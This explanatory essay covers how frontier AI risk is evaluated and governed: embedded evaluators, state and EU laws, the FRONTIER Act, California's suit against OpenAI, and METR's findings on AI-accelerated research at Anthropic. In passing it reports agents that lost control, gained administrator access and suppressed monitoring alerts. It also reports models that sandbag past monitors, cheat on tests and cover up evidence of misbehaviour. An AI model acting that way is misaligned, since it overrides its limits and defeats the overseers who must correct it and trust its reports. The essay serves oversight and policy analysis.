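Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to use evidence from the company's systems, documents and people. Evaluators may read that staff review every warning from a monitor, hear an engineer admit that they often don't, and then test the live system to find out which is true. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing them more.

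Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping evaluators inside companies continuously, because a company can change its models, monitors and permissions within weeks of an inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, and banking regulators maintain a similar presence at the largest US banks. Where companies won't yet host evaluators permanently, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. They also discuss surprise visits like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which give a company no time to prepare.

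Inspectors on site will inevitably see and overhear things they didn't come for. Nuclear plants therefore escort visitors in protected areas, and the IAEA's inspectors may visit only agreed points in a facility. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms and can read but not change a bank's systems. Similar rules are already in use in AI. In the OpenAI pilot, the company's staff accompanied the evaluators and gave them devices that never left the premises.

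Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator who has to wait before joining a competitor may be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately. That's a fair answer to the fear of poaching, but the same evaluators may work at several rival companies, and they will remember at one what they learned at another. Tight security also hurts the evaluation, since an engineer is less likely to admit to a problem when a minder is in the room.

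Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also come to see things as the company does. They eat with its staff, depend on their goodwill for information, and may hope to work there one day. The NRC rotates its inspectors, and senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock et al. recommend similar measures, along with periodic reviews of the findings by colleagues who haven't been embedded. But much of a permanent evaluator's value comes from knowing the company's systems well, and with rotation each replacement has to learn them again. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them already have ties to the companies. Business ties add to the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, which Anthropic has named as an embedded evaluator, was already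 Anthropic's commercial partner.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on authority. An NRC inspector works for the government and has a legal right to enter the plant. An embedded evaluator is there by invitation, on terms the company has accepted, and can't order it to stop anything. Charnock and colleagues try to make up for some of this with rules for escalating findings. A senior employee would be formally responsible for responding to them. Serious problems that remained unsolved would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually, in the worst cases, to a government. METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot mentions no such procedure. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR had no formal recourse if the company had refused.

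Nuclear inspectors also have established standards to inspect against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that AI evaluators do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game such tests. Cotra still thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but she wants the evidence to be public so that other people can judge it and better standards can develop.

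### What Amodei and METR have proposed

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team whether or not other companies did the same, according to Charnock and colleagues. The team would have desks, company laptops, continuing access and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He sees such teams as key to verifying that companies follow the safety practices they claim to have. Anthropic could remove material from a report if it was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, dangerous to security or confidential to someone else, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

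OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised employee-like access. In October, Anthropic gave such access to six METR researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

"Commercially sensitive" is a broad category. It could include an unfavorable finding, such as that a company's monitors don't work, so it matters a great deal who decides what counts. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluators and have them say whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

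METR makes a similar demand in the approach to risk assessment it published that October. When it reviewed Anthropic's August report, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also tells readers when its access was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied on a single internal document and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers can take those terms into account.

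METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what it thinks evaluators should investigate:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse.
- **Control:** whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI research:** how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress.

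METR's approach to incidents includes reading transcripts, studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior, and interviewing employees. Private interviews would probably be the most useful, because staff may tell an outsider about concerns they haven't raised with their managers.

Findings also need to come out while they can still affect a decision. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is still slow when a company can finish and release a model in weeks. Evaluators already inside the company could warn it much sooner, but the public would have to wait.

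When a redaction is disclosed, readers know that something is missing but can't check it. In METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, for example, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR saw those findings, but readers have to take its word on them.

As long as letting evaluators in is voluntary, it also puts the companies that do so at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's records could end up in court, as happened when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that lets evaluators in accepts that risk and the embarrassment of whatever they publish, while a competitor can avoid both by keeping them out.

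## The case for legal duties and government testing

If a law required every developer to admit evaluators, admitting them would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. A law could also deal with the main weakness of a voluntary promise to halt, which is that the company can rewrite it when keeping it gets expensive. Supporters of legal duties want a public authority that can hold companies to their promises, and some want it to be able to stop a dangerous model even when the company has promised nothing.

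These aims call for different laws. A legislature can require each company to follow whatever safety framework the company publishes, or set a level of danger at which every company must halt. California, New York and Illinois have required companies to follow their own frameworks, but let the companies decide how much danger is too much.

Opponents think the tests are too immature to write into law. A rule that required today's methods could delay useful work, and a legislature would be slow to correct it.

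### What California and New York enforce

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the model for the other two states. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outsiders to assess both.

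SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. SB 53 could have banned companies from running risks that meet this definition, but it only requires them to explain how they assess and manage those risks.

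Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could probably meet that requirement by truthfully reporting that none were involved. For models used internally, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

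A company that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to quietly ignore its framework but does little to stop the company from changing it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. That is looser than Anthropic's policy, which requires publication by the day a change takes effect. A rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026 would be lawful if the company published its reasons.

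The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a company can't easily break a promise to "consider" pausing. And because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, a company might break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaching its compliance document. SB 53 partly closes this gap by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

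Outsiders may learn more from whistleblower protections. If staff who work on critical safety risks tell the attorney general that their developer has broken the law, the developer can't punish them for it. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections don't cover an engineer on another team who notices the problem, although other California laws may help.

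SB 53's rules on reporting incidents have a gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face attack, so whether OpenAI had to report it would probably have depended on how lawyers read the deception clause.

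California had considered stronger rules in SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature calls SB 53 much narrower and a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters dropped the audits to address opposition, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

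Something similar happened in New York. The 2025 version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable risk" meant, since no test score defined it, but the ban would have let the state object to a release that the company's own framework allowed. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that version with a text that is close to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

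New York still goes further than California in a few ways. It requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law at the developers' expense. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people. The law has no equivalent rule against operating a model that the developer knows to be dangerous.

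### Illinois's annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the section on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework.

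The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions, though the company can restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on site. The auditor's report must say whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This would address the frequent lack of internal audit, one of the worst gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks.

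But the auditor measures the company against rules the company wrote. Suppose a framework says the developer "may consider" a pause when a model passes a threshold. If a model passes it and the leadership considers a pause but carries on, an auditor could honestly report full compliance. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model, and an annual audit could come months after the model's release.

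The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, but the company can redact their copy too, so they may see less than the auditor did. The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

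Two California bills addressed who should do such work. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. A developer could then use the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage, so the bill rewarded outside checks instead of requiring them. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. In that form, neither bill set a level of danger at which a company would have to halt.

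### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it makes testing a legal duty and lets an authority act on the result. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's figure. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

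The Act leaves the details of these tests to other documents, mainly the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This commitment to halt has official backing, but each company defines the risk tiers that serve as its thresholds.

The code expects signatories to use independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be acceptable. It may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few people can do this work, so an exception of this kind is hard to avoid. But unless officials check how a company searched, it can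 make little effort to find evaluators and still claim the exception.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

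No fixed level of danger triggers a recall, so the Commission has to decide case by case. This avoids putting a crude threshold into law, but officials would have to act against a powerful company on evidence the company would probably dispute.

The powers also cover only the European market. If the Commission made a company withdraw a model, the company's staff in California could keep using it. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, so Europe's recall power would have been a poor tool for preventing it.

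### What government testers can do after a bad result

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test models before release, but neither is a regulator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has no general power to keep products off the market.

Both institutes have relied on agreements with the companies. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The announced terms did not let it delay a release. AISI's access also depends on companies' cooperation, and no British statute requires a company to submit a model for testing or to wait for the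 result before releasing it.

After a bad result, an institute can tell the company what it found and press for better safeguards. It can also warn other parts of the government and publish what its agreements and national security allow. But the company still decides what to do with the model. AISI could publish its results on Mythos Preview, for instance, but couldn't order Anthropic to hold the model back.

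Under this arrangement, engineers may be more willing to show a flaw to a tester who can't use it against their employer, and the institutes can change their tests as the science changes, without waiting for a new law. But a company with problems to hide has less reason to take part, and one that dislikes the findings can offer less access next time.

### The FRONTIER Act

People who fear that laws would lock in bad tests can cite Anthropic's three-month testing schedule, which the company dropped after about a year. If Congress had made that schedule law in 2023, every developer might still be following it.

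A bill in Congress is meant to avoid this problem by writing the goal into law and leaving the methods to licensed evaluators. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits that vary with the size of the developer.

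A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organizations that assess companies' practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Because this power covers development, it could apply to a training run or an internal test, while Europe's market powers can't easily be used on either.

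Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that "freezing" a perfect set of rules won't work because the technology changes faster than the law. The bill instead holds companies and verifiers to the standard of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk. Verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of any whose work proved inadequate in practice.

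This is a reasonable answer to the fear of frozen tests, but it depends heavily on what counts as "adequate". Two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model, and the bill can't supply the science needed to settle their disagreement. It may also take a serious accident to show that a verifier's methods were poor.

The power to halt has a different problem, which Fathom points out when it says the government should be able to push companies to fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Capability tests rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI's biology tests on Astra, for example, led the company to treat the model as High as a precaution, and a lawyer would struggle to prove an imminent disaster from those results. A lower legal threshold would be easier to meet, but it would also stop more models that turned out to be safe.

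| Regime | Must a company follow its own framework? | Must an outsider test or audit? | Who can order a halt because a model is dangerous? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies that sign the code commit to doing so | Outside tests under the code, with exceptions | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
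| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, but the company must disclose how far outsiders were involved | The Act gives nobody this power | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | No, but the company must disclose how far outsiders were involved | The Act gives nobody this power | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 | The rules on frameworks and audits give nobody this power | $1 million, then $3 million |
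| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | It would require risk-management plans | Review by licensed organizations | The commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Civil or criminal penalties |

Federal action could also override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft bill that would override state rules on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the draft. Supporters want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Depending on the final text, federal law might end Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

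In September 2026 the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the larger package could be combined in time for a vote in December. Other Republican leaders were less keen. President Trump dismissed the AI companies' calls for regulation and said strong rules would bankrupt them, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

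Other proposals address the halt more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. That would help a company carry out a halt, but someone would still have to decide on one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing and deploying "superintelligence". According to WLRN, their summary includes systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. The law would then set the level at which developers must halt, but "human cognitive performance" covers so many abilities that regulators would need to choose which to test and how well a model had to do on them.

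### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also sue a developer under laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

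Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

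Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK explains that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying misaligned agents. He also said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

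His point about openness deserves some weight, because the state is relying partly on what OpenAI disclosed. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. If candid reports mainly lead to lawsuits, companies will have a reason to write fewer of them. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations, and a company can't reasonably expect immunity for everything it admits.

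The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, though the state could try to count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

The court orders he is asking for could matter much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could impose conditions on internal testing that SB 53 doesn't contain, and OpenAI couldn't revise them the way it can revise its own framework.

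To win, the state has to persuade a court that old laws on business practices and public nuisance apply to how a company tests software. No court had ruled on that when Bonta filed the suit, four months after the attack. OpenAI had already released Astra by then.

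## The case that test results are too uncertain to decide a release

A promise to halt, an evaluator inside the company and a law that allows a recall all depend on someone judging from the evidence that a model is too dangerous. Skeptics doubt that the evidence can support that judgment. Some think tests miss real dangers, so a good result is little evidence that a model is safe. Others think tests exaggerate what models can do, so a halt based on them might stop useful work needlessly.

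Evaluators concede much of the argument that test results are too uncertain to decide a release. METR argued in a January 2025 post that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. AISI doesn't think anyone can yet certify a model as safe. Much of the disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is weak.

### What a failed attack proves

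Breaking into a test network without cheating shows that a model has the ability to do so, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have been unlucky or used the wrong prompts.

Luck can strongly affect the result when testers make only a few attempts. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing it fail every time. Even after ten failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

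An attacker can also keep trying. If only one attempt in fifty works, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 150 straight failures to rule out a one-in-fifty success rate.

Testers can reduce the effect of bad luck by running more attempts, if they have the time and computing power. Weak elicitation is harder to fix because they don't know which prompt or tool they failed to think of. That is why OpenAI calls its biology results on Astra a lower bound.

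Evaluators can reply that a company rarely needs proof that a capability is absent. It can set its threshold well below the level at which serious harm becomes likely, and treat a doubtful result as if the model had crossed it. OpenAI did something like this when it treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. The approach works well when the response is a stronger filter or tighter security, because a company can add these unnecessarily without much harm. It's much harder to defend when the response is a halt, because a false alarm then blocks a release. Nobody knows how wide the margin should be, which is why Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024.

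A test of a safeguard also can't show that the company has it switched on. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and had to lower its assessment of that area retroactively, according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Tests of the filters would not have revealed the gap, however well the filters performed, which is a good argument for letting evaluators inspect the systems a company actually runs.

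### Models that recognize a test or cheat on it

A model that can tell it is in a test could behave better than it would in real use, or do badly on purpose. During one training run, OpenAI's o3 wrote increasingly often that it might be in a test, and Astra can underperform in ways that get past monitors. These findings are stronger evidence of the models' capabilities than of their usual behavior, because a model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior, and Astra was told to underperform. Still, a tester who gets a reassuring result now has to consider whether the model produced it on purpose.

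Cheating can push a score the other way. To calculate its best-known measure, the time horizon, METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks. One of them, writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts almost 24 hours on average. But he thinks it's a mistake to measure a problem's difficulty by how long a person needs. A job that takes a person a long time just because it involves a lot of typing might be easy for a model.

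When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

A model's measured time horizon can depend on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take an expert 20 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is below 20 hours. Counting it as success raises the rate to 70% and puts the horizon above 20 hours, possibly far above, because the test may contain few longer tasks to show where the model starts to fail. Throwing out the runs with cheating gives four out of seven, or 57%.

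None of these choices is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it could do the work, but it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Under a rule that required a halt at 20 hours, the tester's choice would determine whether the company had to stop.

Evaluators can publish the result under each scoring method and read the transcripts to see what the model did. METR has also released MALT, a hand-reviewed collection of transcripts in which models cheat, sandbag or otherwise undermine a test, sometimes because someone prompted them to. Researchers can use known cases like these to check whether their detection methods work.

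All of this requires reliable records. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and said developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as critical security systems. Gaps in the records had already limited METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

### Tests that models outgrow

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI suspects this has happened to two of its biology tests. It has also happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can automate AI research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

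A company can't use a saturated test, which every new model passes, to argue that its newest model is still below a threshold and therefore safe. The test also can't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far stronger.

Testers can write harder questions, but that takes time, and those may become too easy as well. Companies have therefore turned to other evidence, such as asking their staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) used this approach in a survey published in May. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question, and had made them 3 times as fast. METR expects speed to rise more than value, since people may use the time they save for less important work. It also gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported.

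Estimates for Anthropic's staff vary even more. Anthropic claimed a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that claim very unlikely to be true if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started instead from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Using standard economic models, he calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. But he had to assume that each line of code was as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

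Counts of this kind can replace a saturated test only if people agree on what the counts measure. A researcher who writes eight times as much code may not get eight times as much research done if they spend the rest of the day waiting for experiments to finish.

### Whether tests make it easier to carry on

For people who think companies should stop building stronger models, a better test could make things worse, because politicians and the public might come to believe that any model that passes is acceptable and give less attention to whether anyone should build it. The White House Accord gives its auditors a narrow job, which lends this worry some support.

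The blogger thezvi is close to this position. He thinks that if AI takes over AI research as quickly as current trends suggest, it would probably kill everyone, and that the companies could stop or others could stop them. But he also praises Anthropic for giving METR access, wants Congress to see METR's full findings, and uses METR's results to argue that the situation is urgent.

An evaluator's best reply is probably that people who want a halt need evidence too, and without outside tests they would have to rely on what the companies choose to say. This reply is persuasive only if a bad result can lead to a halt. If companies always respond to bad results by adding another safeguard and carrying on, the skeptics are right that testing mostly helps companies continue.

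### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

In 2026, Anthropic and METR spent months trying to work out whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold in the company's safety framework. They had far better evidence than an ordinary test provides, but they still couldn't reach a clear answer.

The threshold addresses the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model could then arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on the next one.

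Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July version of Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

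Both conditions leave room for argument. Somebody has to choose a measure of capabilities, decide when AI began to contribute "much", and pick the fastest sustained period before that. If Anthropic picked a slow period, progress would count as doubled too easily, and if it picked one in which AI was already helping a lot, it might miss a real doubling.

### The February report and METR's objections

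Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but the argument relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

In its May review, METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys like this.

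METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument looked mainly at whether a model could fully automate research. AI could speed research up a great deal before it replaced the researchers, and that could be dangerous too.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It eventually agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. Relying on the lack of such reports was reasonable for a model that many people had been using for months, but it wouldn't work for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

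### What Anthropic published in August

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July and rated the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its main products and systems.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

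METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out Anthropic's uncertainty about the estimate and how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

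In September Anthropic published another measure, the R&D Automation Index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, with a human overseeing it. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no standard way to measure this, and that using AI systems to assess AI-generated work carries risks. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the models are improving, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doing the parts that matter most.

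### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's own investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Staff worked from Anthropic's records and held about fifteen interviews. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and didn't get to. thezvi quotes a summary of the data they saw:

- scores for internal models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks
- computing used in training, and records of how efficiently Anthropic used it
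- staff numbers, and which people were responsible for which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys about how much AI helped

The evidence included data on three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could place each model on the same timeline as Anthropic's public models because it knew when most employees could first use it.

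METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Most of the team agreed with this figure, but not all. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a tester can say clearly what the model has to do and grade the result.

The two ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, imply very different amounts of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective computing grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. It would grow about 17-fold at 1.3 times the normal speed and 729-fold at 3 times. METR's estimate is about scores on tasks, so it doesn't translate exactly into computing, but the example gives a rough sense of how far apart the two ends are.

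METR's benchmark estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

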